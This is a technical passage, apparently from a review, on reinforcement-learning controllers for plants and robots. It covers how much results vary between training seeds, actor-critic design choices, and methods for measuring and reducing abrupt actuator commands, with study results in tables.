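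The coefficient of variation allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales, but it depends on which reward counts as zero. This matters for controllers, whose reward is often the negative of an error. A policy with a mean reward of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.1 in absolute value. A policy with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a coefficient of 0.2, although it performs better and varies less.

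All of these measures compare finished runs. Chan and colleagues also measured how far the return drops within a run from its earlier best. If the return climbs to 90 and later falls to 60, the drop is 30, even if the run recovers before it ends. This measure detects late collapse, which a comparison of final scores can miss.

A small spread between runs is good only if the scores are high, since runs that all fail also have similar scores. When Tanaka and Mahmood compared the spread of four methods, they therefore left out 27 of 48 tasks because at least one method scored below 200 out of 1,000 on each, even in a near-best run.

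### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 20% and five seeds, that is 0.8⁵, or 33%. So a developer who trains five times has a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten seeds reduce this to 11%, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rarer failures need many more runs:

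| Failure rate | Chance that five runs show none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible when every run succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five runs, 26% after ten, and about 3% after 100.

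Measuring how much training runs differ requires a new seed for each run. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents training software built on the robot simulator Gazebo, trained a policy five times on a simulated hovering task with the same seed. The five policies had identical weights and a return of 18.43. Five different seeds gave a mean return of 18.08 with a coefficient of variation of 7%. Repeating a seed is still a useful check that the software can recreate a policy.

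A 20% failure rate matters less if the developer notices the failures. If a failed run shows up at once in the simulator, the developer can discard it and train again, and the chance that five runs all fail is only 0.03%. The failures then mainly waste computing time, though choosing the best run biases its test score. The failure rate is a bigger problem if the controller trains on the plant, if it retrains itself in service, or if a bad policy looks normal under the test conditions.

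### How large the spread is

The most extensive measurements come from Tanaka and Mahmood, who trained each of four methods 100 times on every task, using simulated robots and simple mechanisms. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training. On the 21 tasks where all four methods had some success, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles averaged 29% of the possible range for PPO and 20% for SAC. In a task where a walking robot has to stand up, PPO runs scored between about 200 and 900 out of 1,000. The largest spread in their experiments with supervised learning, such as image classification, was 5%.

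PPO's spread averaged 33% over the last 100,000 of its 10 million steps, slightly more than over the whole run. Runs that learn slowly but reach the same level in the end could account for part of such a spread, but they do not explain PPO's results.

The other two methods, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, learn a model of the system and use it to plan a short way ahead, much as MPC does. A critic estimates the reward beyond that point. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 had the narrowest spreads, at 12% and 18%, and both also scored higher. Across all 48 tasks, TD-MPC's median score was 40% of the maximum, compared with 29% for PPO and 26% for SAC, and it trained for a twentieth as many steps as PPO. Learning a model therefore improved both the average and the spread, but in 17 of the 48 tasks even a near-best TD-MPC run scored below 200.

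A method can improve the average score but leave the spread between runs almost unchanged. Tanaka and Mahmood also compared deep Q-learning with Rainbow, a refined version of it, on five Atari games. Rainbow raised the median score from 23% to 57% of the maximum, and its near-worst runs scored higher than the near-best runs of deep Q-learning, but the spread fell only from 17% to 14%.

The spread can be much smaller when the program learns from a fixed set of recorded data instead of collecting its own. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals this way, and the success rate typically varied by about 5 to 7 percentage points between seeds. For two of the four methods, though, settings with higher success rates often varied more between seeds, so tuning for average success alone may widen the spread.

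### The Alberta study of a water-treatment pump

In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an actor-critic method cause the differences between runs. They ran over 33,000 experiments on one industrial task, in which the policy chose the gains of a PID controller for the backwash pump of a drinking-water plant.

They trained on a simulator rather than the plant itself. The simulator calculates flow from pump speed, using a quadratic formula fitted to data from the treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. In each trial, the policy picks three gains between 0 and 20, and a PID controller with those gains runs the pump for 55 seconds. The reward is the negative of a measure of flow error, in which flow more than 5% above the set point counts five times as heavily. Most combinations of gains perform badly, and changing one gain shifts the best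 values of the other two. Each run had 5,000 trials. They ran each configuration with ten seeds, and most experiments covered seven learning rates between 0.00012 and 0.09.

The task has no state, meaning that the policy receives no measurements and its choice affects only the reward of the same trial. This removed many of the complications of full control and made it practical to run so many experiments. It also means that training produces a set of three PID gains, which an engineer can read and check like any others.

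#### Why the critic matters so much

One group of experiments varied how far the actor relied on the critic. In these, the program makes a choice of gains more likely or less likely according to the sign and size of a weight:

weight = λR + (1 − λ)Q − v

R is the reward that followed, Q is the critic's estimate, v is a running average of past rewards, and λ sets the mix of R and Q. Suppose v is −0.2, and a poor choice has an R of −0.3 but a Q of −0.1. With λ = 0, the weight is +0.1 and the poor choice becomes more likely. With λ = 0.9, the weight is −0.08 and the choice becomes less likely, as it should.

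In the experiments, λ = 0 gave a high spread between runs for every type of policy. A value of 0.3 recovered most of the lost performance, and 0.9 worked best. Setting λ = 1, which drops the critic, tended to worsen results for some types, because a single reward is noisy and the critic averages over many.

Shah and colleagues conclude that critic error is a major cause of the differences between runs, and other results support this. A critic with 256 units per layer instead of 64 made runs more alike at every learning rate. PPO, which needs no learned critic in this task, was among the most reliable methods. Both comparisons change more than the critic's error, but it would be surprising if such different changes all helped for unrelated reasons.

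#### Three ways to keep a command within its limits

The policy picks gains at random from a probability distribution, which training gradually narrows. This distribution is usually Gaussian (bell-shaped), so samples can fall outside the allowed range. If the largest allowed gain is 20, and the distribution has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 3, about a quarter of the samples exceed the limit and the program has to cut them back to 20. A squashed Gaussian keeps samples within the limits by passing each one through an S-shaped function that flattens towards them. A beta distribution only produces values within the limits, so its samples need no correction.

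The difference affects how the actor learns. Many programs use a *pathwise* gradient, which measures how the critic's estimate would change if the sampled command moved slightly. If the program has cut a sample back to 20, moving the sample slightly doesn't change the estimate, so the actor learns nothing from it. The alternative, a *likelihood-ratio* gradient, makes a sampled command more likely if it did well, without needing to calculate the effect of moving it.

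Beta policies gave the best combination of high reward and low spread, and five of the six algorithms performed almost equally well with them. Several other configurations beat squashed Gaussians, the usual default for SAC, on both measures. Changing the distribution often mattered more than changing the algorithm. These comparisons use the ten best settings for each pairing of algorithm and distribution, so they describe carefully tuned programs. Tuning was especially important for DDPG, the method in Siraskar's valve study, because very few of its settings combined high reward with low spread.

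With the default of one actor update per trial, beta policies often took two to three times as many trials as Gaussian policies to approach their final level. A developer who tried a beta policy with default settings and stopped at the usual time could easily reject it. Ten updates per trial removed most of the difference. Beta policies also don't protect against a bad critic. At λ = 0 and the default learning rate, they collapsed more severely than Gaussian policies.

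#### What each change did

The results below are for the pump task and give spread as the coefficient of variation. GreedyAC samples many candidate commands and learns from those the critic rates highest.

| Change | Average reward | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 instead of 0 | Higher | Lower |
| Larger critic | Not reported | Lower |
| Beta policy instead of squashed Gaussian, both tuned | Higher | Lower |
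| 30 actor updates per trial instead of 1, beta policy | Much higher | Lower |
| The same change, Gaussian policy | Almost unchanged | About 4 times as high for SAC, 2 times for PPO and GreedyAC |
| Likelihood-ratio instead of pathwise gradient, squashed Gaussian | Similar | Lower |
| Adaptive critic updates instead of one per trial, ten actor updates | Higher | About 1/11 for Gaussian, 1/5 for beta |
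| More candidate commands in GreedyAC | Higher | Lower |
| Penalty on moving far from the previous policy in SAC | Mostly similar or lower | Mostly higher |

Increasing the number of actor updates helps beta policies but destabilises Gaussian ones, so no single number is right for all policies. Adding updates is still safer than raising the learning rate. When the critic was learning fast, performance collapsed if the Gaussian actor's learning rate was increased tenfold, but stayed relatively stable with ten times as many updates at the original rate.

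Adaptive critic updating is the most broadly useful of these changes. Before each actor update, the program trains the critic until its squared error on a batch of data falls below 0.001 or the critic has been updated 100 times. Fixed numbers of 10 or 100 updates did about as well, but a developer would have to find the number that suits the task. A fixed number did better only for beta policies with one actor update per trial, where both methods performed poorly.

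### What carries over to a plant with a state

In the pump task, the critic's target is an observed reward, which rules out the divergence that can occur when a critic learns from its own estimates. Critic error could well matter more in full control, therefore, than it did here. The simulated flow also responds immediately to the pump speed, without the delay that caused the ripples in Siraskar's valve.

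Shah and colleagues expect their findings on clipped and squashed policies to carry over to plants, because the distortion arises within a single sampled command, whatever the state. This is reasonable, but they have not tested it. They are more cautious about λ = 0.9. On a plant, the alternative to the critic's estimate is a sum of many later rewards, which gets noisier as the horizon lengthens, so the best mix may rely more on the critic. They also expect extra actor updates to have a more complicated effect, because a fast-changing actor keeps changing the critic's target.

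Adaptive critic updating should still help, but its stopping rule is weaker when the critic learns from its own estimates. A small measured error then shows that those estimates are consistent with one another, which is much weaker evidence than agreement with observed rewards. For example, if every reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the critic assigns a value of 100 to every state, its target is 99. The measured error is therefore 1, although the true error is 100.

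The ranking of algorithms doesn't seem to hold across studies. On the pump, PPO was more reliable than SAC with its default policy. In Tanaka and Mahmood's robot tasks, where PPO does need a critic, SAC's results varied less. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the length of training, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The reversal suggests that developers should repeat the comparison on a simulator of their own plant, with enough seeds to reveal failures.

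### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Some runs go wrong because the network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Saturation can cause this. Many networks use the S-shaped function tanh, whose slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5, so a unit with an input of 5 learns thousands of times more slowly than one with an input of 0. Loss of plasticity is a particular concern for controllers that must keep learning as the plant changes.

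One remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer for each input to keep them in a moderate range. Another is continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units with new ones. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates both for robots that keep learning from a stream of data. Its networks use tanh, so it adapts continual backpropagation to rate saturated units as less useful and replace them first.

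Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether normalisation also makes runs more alike. They applied layer normalisation, a second kind that rescales the output of the last hidden layer, and both together. For PPO, the changes either narrowed the spread between runs with little loss of performance or raised the overall score, and the combination worked particularly well. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or increased. They kept the default settings throughout, so SAC might respond better after retuning. Normalisation is therefore a promising first step for developers who use PPO, but its benefit for SAC is uncertain.

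Exploration may also affect plasticity. In experiments on PPO with Gaussian policies, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*) found that the policy's standard deviation, which sets how widely it explores, significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. A developer who adjusts the standard deviation to collect better data may therefore also change how well the network can learn from that data, so it makes sense to check both.

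### Changing the problem instead of the algorithm

A developer can also make training more reliable by changing the task that the program practises. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a laboratory helicopter, a pivoting beam with two motors. The controller sets a voltage between −24 and 24 volts ten times a second to hold the beam at a target angle. The reward is minus the distance from that angle. They compared two versions of the training task:

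| Setting | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | 80 seconds | 100,000 seconds |
| Target angle | The same eight targets every time | Random, with a new target every 10 seconds on average |
| Starting angle | 0° | Random |
| Measurements and commands | Original units | Normalised |
| Weight of the penalty on commands | 0 | 0.25 |

Each change has a plausible purpose. Normalising keeps large numbers from destabilising the network's updates. Random targets prevent the policy from memorising one sequence, and random starts expose it to angles it would otherwise rarely reach early in training. In the longer version, a training run of a million steps is a single episode unless the beam tips too far.

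To separate the effects, Schäfer and colleagues added changes to the baseline one at a time, then removed them one at a time from the new version. This is better than only adding them, because a change may help only in combination with others. For each version, they trained PPO with its default settings and ten seeds. They tested every policy on the fixed sequence of targets, which favours the baseline because it was trained on that sequence.

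Training in the new version was more reliable and needed fewer samples in simulation. In a related conference abstract, Schäfer and Rehrl say that normalised measurements, random starts, longer episodes and the penalty on commands measurably improved both reliability and sample efficiency, on the hardware as well as in simulation. The evidence on spread is stronger for the simulator, where there were ten seeds, but spread was measured by the standard deviation of returns, which can understate a minority of failed runs. On the real helicopter, Schäfer and colleagues trained one policy from scratch with the new version, which shows that training on the machine is feasible but not how much repeated runs would differ. A million steps at ten per second take about 28 hours, so ten repeats would occupy the machine for more than 11 days.

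### Training in stages

Siraskar's valve study is an earlier example from process control of making the task harder during training. After many failed attempts, Siraskar set the simulated process's time delay to zero, and training quickly stabilised. This led to a method called Graded Learning, in which the policy first learns with a short delay and little valve friction, then continues from the same weights on a slightly harder version of the task.

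Over six grades, the delay rose from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds and the friction from a tenth of its full value to all of it. The whole sequence took 8,430 episodes and 39 hours. An engineer can carry it out without writing a new algorithm, and can use the first grades to test the reward and the training settings quickly. If training fails at a particular grade, the engineer knows which increase in difficulty to examine first.

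Staged training produced a working controller where many direct attempts had not, but Siraskar did not repeat it with different seeds, so it is unclear whether the method improves average performance, reduces variation between runs or benefited from a good run. Siraskar cites Henderson and colleagues on seeds as a possible reason for the study's puzzling results, some of which do look hard to interpret without repeats. For example, Siraskar set the exploration noise to halve about every 150 episodes, but the noise faded at first and then surged after about 650 episodes. With a decay rate ten times as fast, the noise showed no sign of fading after 1,200 episodes. Chance, an interaction between settings or a software fault could produce such a pattern.

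A fair test of staged training would run the direct method for the same 8,430 episodes and compare at least 14 runs of each method. If direct training failed one time in five, 14 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Showing that staging reduced the failure rate would take many more runs.

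## Experiments that measure and reduce abrupt actuator commands

A reliable training method can still produce policies that shake the valve, because the return may hardly depend on how the valve moves. An engineer has to measure the command signal itself to find out whether a policy does this.

### Three measures of a command

*Total command travel* adds up the size of every change in the command:

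travel = |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂| + |u₄ − u₃| + …

A valve that switches between 40% and 60% every second travels 1,200 percentage points a minute, while one that ramps steadily from 40% to 60% over a minute travels 20.

The *number of reversals* is how many times the command changes direction. The switching valve reverses 59 times in the minute and the ramp never does. This measure picks up small movements that add little to travel. For example, a valve that jitters by 0.1 points ten times a second travels 60 points a minute but reverses about 600 times. The engineer has to choose a threshold below which a movement doesn't count, or sensor noise will dominate the result.

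A *frequency-weighted smoothness score* comes from Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. A Fourier transform first splits the command into sine waves. The score multiplies the amplitude M of each wave by its frequency f and adds up the results:

Sm = (2 / n·fₛ) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

Here n is the number of waves and fₛ is the sampling frequency. A lower score means a smoother command. A 10-point wave that repeats every two seconds adds ten times as much to the score as a 10-point wave that repeats every 20 seconds. It adds the same amount as a one-point wave that repeats five times a second. Mysore and colleagues include all frequencies because neural networks' commands did not always have a clear peak at one frequency. They warn that scores for different control problems are not necessarily comparable.

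None of these measures shows whether the controller controls the plant well. For example, a pump stuck at full voltage has no travel, no reversals and a perfect smoothness score.

### Wear, heat and vibration

In heating and ventilation systems, rapid switching may bring a tiny short-term gain but wears out valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment, according to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026). Mysore and colleagues describe an earlier learned controller for a four-rotor drone that followed the pilot's commands reasonably well in simulation. On the real drone, its high-frequency motor commands could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and they used extra power, which shortened its flights.

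Commands can also make a plant vibrate if they alternate near its natural frequency, the rate at which it swings when left alone. Sababha, Font and Daqaq (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action*, measured this on a metal cylinder mounted on springs in a water channel. The flow sheds vortices that shake the cylinder, and a motor can rotate it back and forth to counteract them. When a conventional controller rotated the cylinder at its natural frequency, the cylinder vibrated with an amplitude of 0.65 diameters. At 1.6 times that frequency and the same peak speed, the amplitude was below 0.05 diameters because the rotation no longer excited the resonance.

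### Actuator lag on a vibrating cylinder

Sababha and colleagues trained a PPO policy to control the motor directly, then ran the conventional controller as a benchmark. The policy sent a command every 100 milliseconds, but the motor took about 200 milliseconds to reach full speed. Given only the cylinder's position and velocity, the policy learned a slow rotation that reduced the vibration by up to 80%.

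When they added the last two commands to the policy's inputs, training produced a much faster rotation and the reduction exceeded 95%. The dominant frequency rose above 2.5 times the cylinder's natural frequency of 1.96 hertz (cycles per second), or about 4.9 hertz. The maximum possible with one command every 100 milliseconds is 5 hertz. They argue that without past commands, the policy could not allow for the lag and so settled on a slow, cautious strategy. They show only one training history for each version, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, the better policy gave more abrupt commands, so a developer who judged the two by smoothness alone would have picked the worse one.

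### The tandem-cylinder experiment

Sababha and Daqaq (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations*, put two such cylinders in line, with the second in the wake of the first and a separate motor for each. The policy chose a command between −1 and 1 for each motor ten times a second, based on about 1.5 seconds of past positions and commands. The reward was minus the average vibration of the two cylinders, with no penalty on the commands. They trained the policy with PPO on the equipment itself, in episodes of about 26 seconds.

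In the early episodes, the commands covered the whole range. Intermediate values gradually disappeared until both motors received almost only −1 and 1. This bang-bang policy reduced the vibration of each cylinder by about 95%.

During training, the policy first settled on the timing between the two motors and then raised the frequency to 2.27 hertz, well above the cylinders' natural frequency of about 1.3 hertz. In Sababha and Daqaq's interpretation, the rotation makes vortices leave the upstream cylinder at that frequency, too fast to set off its resonance. At the downstream cylinder, the offset in timing seems to break up the interaction between the arriving vortices and the flow around it. This interpretation agrees with earlier research on single cylinders, but Sababha and Daqaq did not study the vortices in this experiment.

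The interpretation explains the frequency but not the extreme values. One likely reason for those is that the reward did not penalize effort, and theory predicts bang-bang control in that case. The motors' inertia also smoothed the switching voltage into a nearly sinusoidal rotation, with peaks of about 600 revolutions per minute upstream and 400 downstream. A square wave between −1 and 1 contains a sine wave of amplitude 1.27 at the same frequency, so it drives the motor harder than any sine wave within those limits.

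Training worked with only some of the settings tested. At a learning rate of 0.001, it never produced a meaningful policy. At 0.0005 and 0.0002, the trained controller reduced the vibration by 80% according to the paper's text, or 85% according to its table. Averaging the vibration over five steps in the reward raised the reduction to 95%, but averaging over 30 steps made training fail again. Sababha and Daqaq report only one result for each setting, so either failure could have come from an unlucky run instead of the setting.

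In a second set-up, only the upstream cylinder had a motor, and its commands depended on how the reward weighted the two cylinders. With equal weights, the policy rotated the upstream cylinder at about 2 hertz. This reduced that cylinder's vibration, but the downstream cylinder's vibration grew during training. With 80% of the weight on the downstream cylinder, the rotation slowed to 0.7 hertz, and the vibration fell by about 70% upstream and 90% downstream. The upstream cylinder's own motion doesn't explain the slow rotation, so an engineer would have to look at the reward to understand it.

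### Chattering that disturbs training

In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) trained a robot arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge with a steady force, using equipment that does not smooth the commands. Their method mixes a conventional controller's commands with the policy's. Several critics estimate the return, and the more they disagree, the less weight the policy gets. The mixed command sets the tool's next position and the gains, which determine how stiffly the tool holds that position and how strongly it damps movement.

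Early in training, the critics' disagreement changed sharply from one step to the next, and the gains fluctuated with it. This caused no problem in simulation, but on the real arm it made the tool chatter, which made the arm harder to control and added noise to the force sensor's readings. The policy and the reward both depend on those readings, so the fluctuating gains also worsened the data the algorithm learned from.

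Cramer and colleagues solved this by averaging the disagreement over ten steps, which is half a second at the hardware's top rate of 20 commands a second, and by giving the policy less influence early on. The arm polished well after eight hours of training and five failures. They don't report the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear how much the averaging helped. The gains also fluctuated in simulation, so a developer who measured how much they changed there, instead of only watching the tool, might have seen the fault before the hardware tests.

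### A penalty on command changes

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

reward = −|level error| − β × |change in command|

The weight β sets how heavily the reward penalizes valve movement relative to level error. If β is 0.01 per percentage point, moving the valve 20 points in one step reduces that step's reward as much as a level error of 0.2 cm. The policy also needs its previous command as an input, because the reward now depends on it.

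The shape of the penalty also matters. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* considers a linear and a logarithmic version, and other papers square the change. In the examples below, the command runs from 0 to 1, and all three movements have the same total travel.

| Movement | Linear, \|Δu\| | Squared, Δu² | Logarithmic, log(1 + \|Δu\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
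| One jump of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ten steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 100 jitters of 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The linear penalty measures how far the actuator travels. The squared penalty discourages jumps but barely penalizes jitter. The logarithmic penalty is lower for one large move than for many small ones, which suits a valve that must sometimes close quickly. Another reason to use it, from the building study, is that early exploration produces large random changes, and a logarithmic penalty on them is less likely to outweigh the rest of the reward.

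In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) used a squared penalty to train a controller to balance a skid-steer loader on its two front wheels. The loader is a five-tonne construction machine that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. In simulation, the controller could balance it after about 250 rounds of training, though with large commands, and the penalties levelled off only at round 600. Lorentz and colleagues relaxed the penalties for another controller that also had to follow changing speed targets, because it sometimes had to reverse direction hard.

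A penalty in the reward affects the actor only through the critic's estimates, which may be wrong. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some earlier studies found such penalties increased oscillation when the policy rarely received a reward.

### CAPS and its successors

Mysore and colleagues avoid the critic by penalising the actor network directly. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), changes what the actor tries to maximise:

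J − λ_T × |π(s) − π(s′)| − λ_S × |π(s) − π(s̃)|

J is the usual objective, π(s) is the command in state s, s′ is the next state, and s̃ is a copy of s with a little random noise added. For each record in a batch, the program calculates the commands for all three states, then adjusts the network to bring those commands closer together while keeping J high. The first penalty, on the difference between π(s) and π(s′), smooths commands over time. The second, on the difference between π(s) and π(s̃), makes commands similar in similar states, so sensor noise has less effect. Neither penalty adds any calculation once the policy is in use.

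The first test of CAPS used the simple plant x′ = x + u, where the best command removes the whole error in one step. Ordinary training produced policies whose commands jumped almost from one extreme to the other, so the plant oscillated around the target. With CAPS, the command was nearly proportional to the error, as it should be.

They also trained 11 policies for each combination of four learning algorithms and four simulated tasks. CAPS improved the average smoothness score in all 16 cases, but the return sometimes fell. With TD3 on a pendulum, for example, the smoothness score dropped from 43.9 to 5.9 (lower is smoother), while the return fell from −153 to −173. On the real drone, CAPS reduced power consumption by almost 80% compared with the earlier controller, whose developers had tried to make commands smooth with an elaborate reward.

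CAPS also penalises steady movement, which is a weakness. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate of movement instead. A valve that opens from 40% to 41% to 42% gets no penalty because it moves by one point each time, while a valve that goes from 40% to 60% and back gets a large penalty. Grad-CAPS also drops the CAPS penalty on nearby states.

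Ahn and colleagues also drop the penalty on differences between commands for nearby states, and they prove that penalizing changes in command over time has part of the same effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, training pulls both of their commands towards that state's command, and therefore towards each other. This does not cover every pair of nearby states, but in their experiments it was enough to make policies less sensitive to noise. Their method, CATS, starts the remaining penalty at zero and raises it steadily during training, so that the policy can learn the task before its commands have to become smooth.

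### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another approach sets a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much the command can change per unit change in its inputs. If the limit is 10 percentage points per centimetre, a 0.1 cm error in the level reading can move the valve by at most 1 percentage point, whereas an unrestricted network might move it by 50.

*TACO* (2025), a study of acrobatic drone flight, limits how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. After each update, the program calculates each layer's maximum magnification and scales down the weights of any layer that exceeds its limit. The limits multiply, so three layers with a limit of 2 can magnify a difference by at most 8, apart from any scaling of the inputs and outputs.

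LipsNet instead calculates and limits the network's sensitivity during operation, which adds computing time to every command. Its successor, LipsNet++, does most of this work during training by penalising high sensitivity. It also filters noise out of the measurements, as *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) describes.

The benefit of limiting how sharply a policy's command can change between neighbouring states is clearest when measurements are unreliable. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), a policy without this limit balanced a pendulum using sharp changes in command, which was optimal with perfect measurements. But when the researchers disturbed the measurements in the most damaging way, that policy could no longer keep the pendulum upright. Under a policy with the limit,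 the pendulum swung only slightly.

A single limit for all states can be too crude. For example, a tank controller may need to respond gently near the set point and sharply near overflow. *L2C2* (2022) therefore uses limits that can differ between regions of the state space.

### Increments and filters

A developer can also change how the policy's commands reach the actuator, without changing the learning algorithm. For example, the policy can command a change in the valve's position instead of the position itself. If the change is limited to 5 percentage points a second, the valve that switched between 40% and 60% can travel at most 300 points a minute instead of 1,200. However, it can still reverse every second, and it needs 20 seconds to go from fully open to closed. The limit also applies only to commands sent as increments. The polishing policy commanded the tool's position as an increment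 but set the gains directly, and the fluctuations were in the gains.

A low-pass filter blends each new command u with the filter's previous output:

y = b × (previous y) + (1 − b) × u

With b = 0.8, the actuator moves 20% of the way towards the new command at each step. A command that alternates at every step shrinks to (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or 11%, of its size. A slowly changing command keeps its size but arrives about 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 steps late. This delay is 0.08 seconds at 50 commands a second, but 8 seconds on a tank that receives a command every two seconds.

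The filter's delay can make a good policy perform badly. On the plant x′ = x + u, the best gain without a filter is 1, but with the filter this gain makes the plant overshoot. Starting from an error of 1, the plant is 0.48 past the target after six steps. The policy can learn to allow for the delay if it is trained with the filter in place and receives the filter's last output as one of its inputs.

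Filters have had mixed results. Lorentz and colleagues could run their speed-tracking controller on the loader without a filter, but a filter with b = 0.8 improved its behaviour. Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently with neural-network controllers, so they turned to training. For the tandem cylinders, the b = 0.8 filter would have cut the 2.27-hertz command to about 17% of its size and probably ruined the result.

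A more selective filter acts only when the controller is about to become unstable. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) used one while training a policy to adjust the gains of a conventional controller on a hydraulic test bench. When a neural network estimated that the force error would not shrink, the filter made the smallest correction that should restore stability. This reduced chattering during training. The filter failed when the proportional gain exceeded 100, possibly because of sensor noise or because 100 corrections a second were too few, so Maitan and colleagues also had to restrict the gains.

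### What smoothing costs

Ahn and colleagues compared several methods on both return and smoothness. The results below are for PPO on three simulated tasks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. Higher returns and lower smoothness scores are better.

| Method | Hopper: return | Hopper: smoothness | Walker: return | Walker: smoothness | Lander: return | Lander: smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
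| No smoothing | 2,658 | 1.16 | 3,510 | 1.68 | 221 | 0.21 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.47 | 3,626 | 0.51 | 206 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.58 | 3,384 | 0.63 | 218 | 0.22 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.54 | 2,344 | 0.99 | 135 | 0.14 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.22 | 4,071 | 0.41 | 227 | 0.19 |

Smoother commands did not always lower the return. CATS improved both measures in all three tasks, while LipsNet++ lowered the return by between 29% and 39%. Ahn and colleagues attribute such losses to smoothing in every direction, including those in which the task requires a quick response. But with SAC instead of PPO, LipsNet++ lowered the return by no more than 6% in any of their five tasks, so the loss also depends on the learning algorithm. Ahn and colleagues developed CATS themselves, and the returns vary widely (by as much as 685 either side of the average for the hopper), so an independent comparison might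 give a different ranking.

Smoothing had a clearer drawback in *Athena-WBC* (2026), which trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate recorded movements. Removing the smoothness penalties from the reward made the robot better at following movements it had not trained on, but its commands then contained more high-frequency energy than those of a baseline policy in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. Adding CAPS gave the largest improvement in tracking error but brought high-frequency energy below the baseline in only 584 clips, while Grad-CAPS did so in most clips. On the hopper and the walker, by contrast, CAPS was slightly smoother than Grad-CAPS. The strength of each penalty probably matters as much as the choice of method, so it is worth trying several strengths and plotting travel against tracking error for each.

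### When an abrupt command is right

Smoothing can hide a bad policy. Suppose a policy switches its valve command between 40% and 60% at every step because its gain is too high. After a filter with b = 0.8, the valve moves only between about 49% and 51%. Operators see a nearly steady valve, but the policy has not changed, and its excessive gain may still cause trouble in other conditions. Logging the command before and after the filter reveals the switching. CAPS changes the policy itself, but too strong a penalty can produce a policy that hardly responds to anything, so its commands also look smooth. An engineer can detect this by disturbing the plant and comparing the recovery with a PID controller's.

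Smoothing can also slow an emergency response. With b = 0.8 and a command every two seconds, a valve needs about 22 seconds to complete 90% of a full closure. The emergency command should therefore bypass the filter and any limit on increments. If the policy must handle emergencies itself, its training needs to include examples of them, because a penalty on command changes would otherwise train it only to move slowly.

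Some tasks need abrupt commands even in normal operation. The loader cannot rise onto two wheels with gentle commands, because it first has to build up energy by rocking. Lorentz and colleagues trained a policy that drove it backward at full speed, then forward, then backward again. This worked in 34 of 37 trials on the real machine, and all three failures happened with the arm higher than in training. The learned controller also used abrupt commands to land the loader softly, driving at full speed forward and then backward. When the controller sent no command, which is the smoothest signal possible, the loader hit the ground hard and rocked back and forth.

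Bang-bang control is correct when the task needs all the force the actuator can give, or when the equipment smooths the command and can withstand the switching. It is also the only choice for a pump that has no settings between on and off. To check a particular case, an engineer can tune a smoother controller for the same task and compare the two on everything that matters to the plant, including wear. If the smoother one does as well, the switching was unnecessary. This comparison is needed when switching is frequent, as with the heat store in Darmstadt. The engineer can also repeat a test with different sensor noise. Switching that follows the physical state, as it should when the loader rocks, will happen at nearly the same moments each time, whereas chattering caused by noise will change between repeats.

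## Tests of methods for explaining a controller's commands

An operator who sees a valve open to an odd position may ask which measurement drove the command, what would have changed it, what the controller is trying to achieve, and what will happen next. These questions need different methods:

| Operator's question | Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurement drove this command? | Gradients, Shapley values | How the command responds to each input |
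| What would have changed it? | Probing, surrogate rules | The command for other inputs |
| What is the controller trying to achieve? | Inverse optimal control, splitting the expected reward into parts | An objective that fits the behaviour, or the rewards that a command should bring |
| What happens next? | Counterfactual trajectories | The plant's simulated future under this command and under alternatives |

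### From measurements to a command

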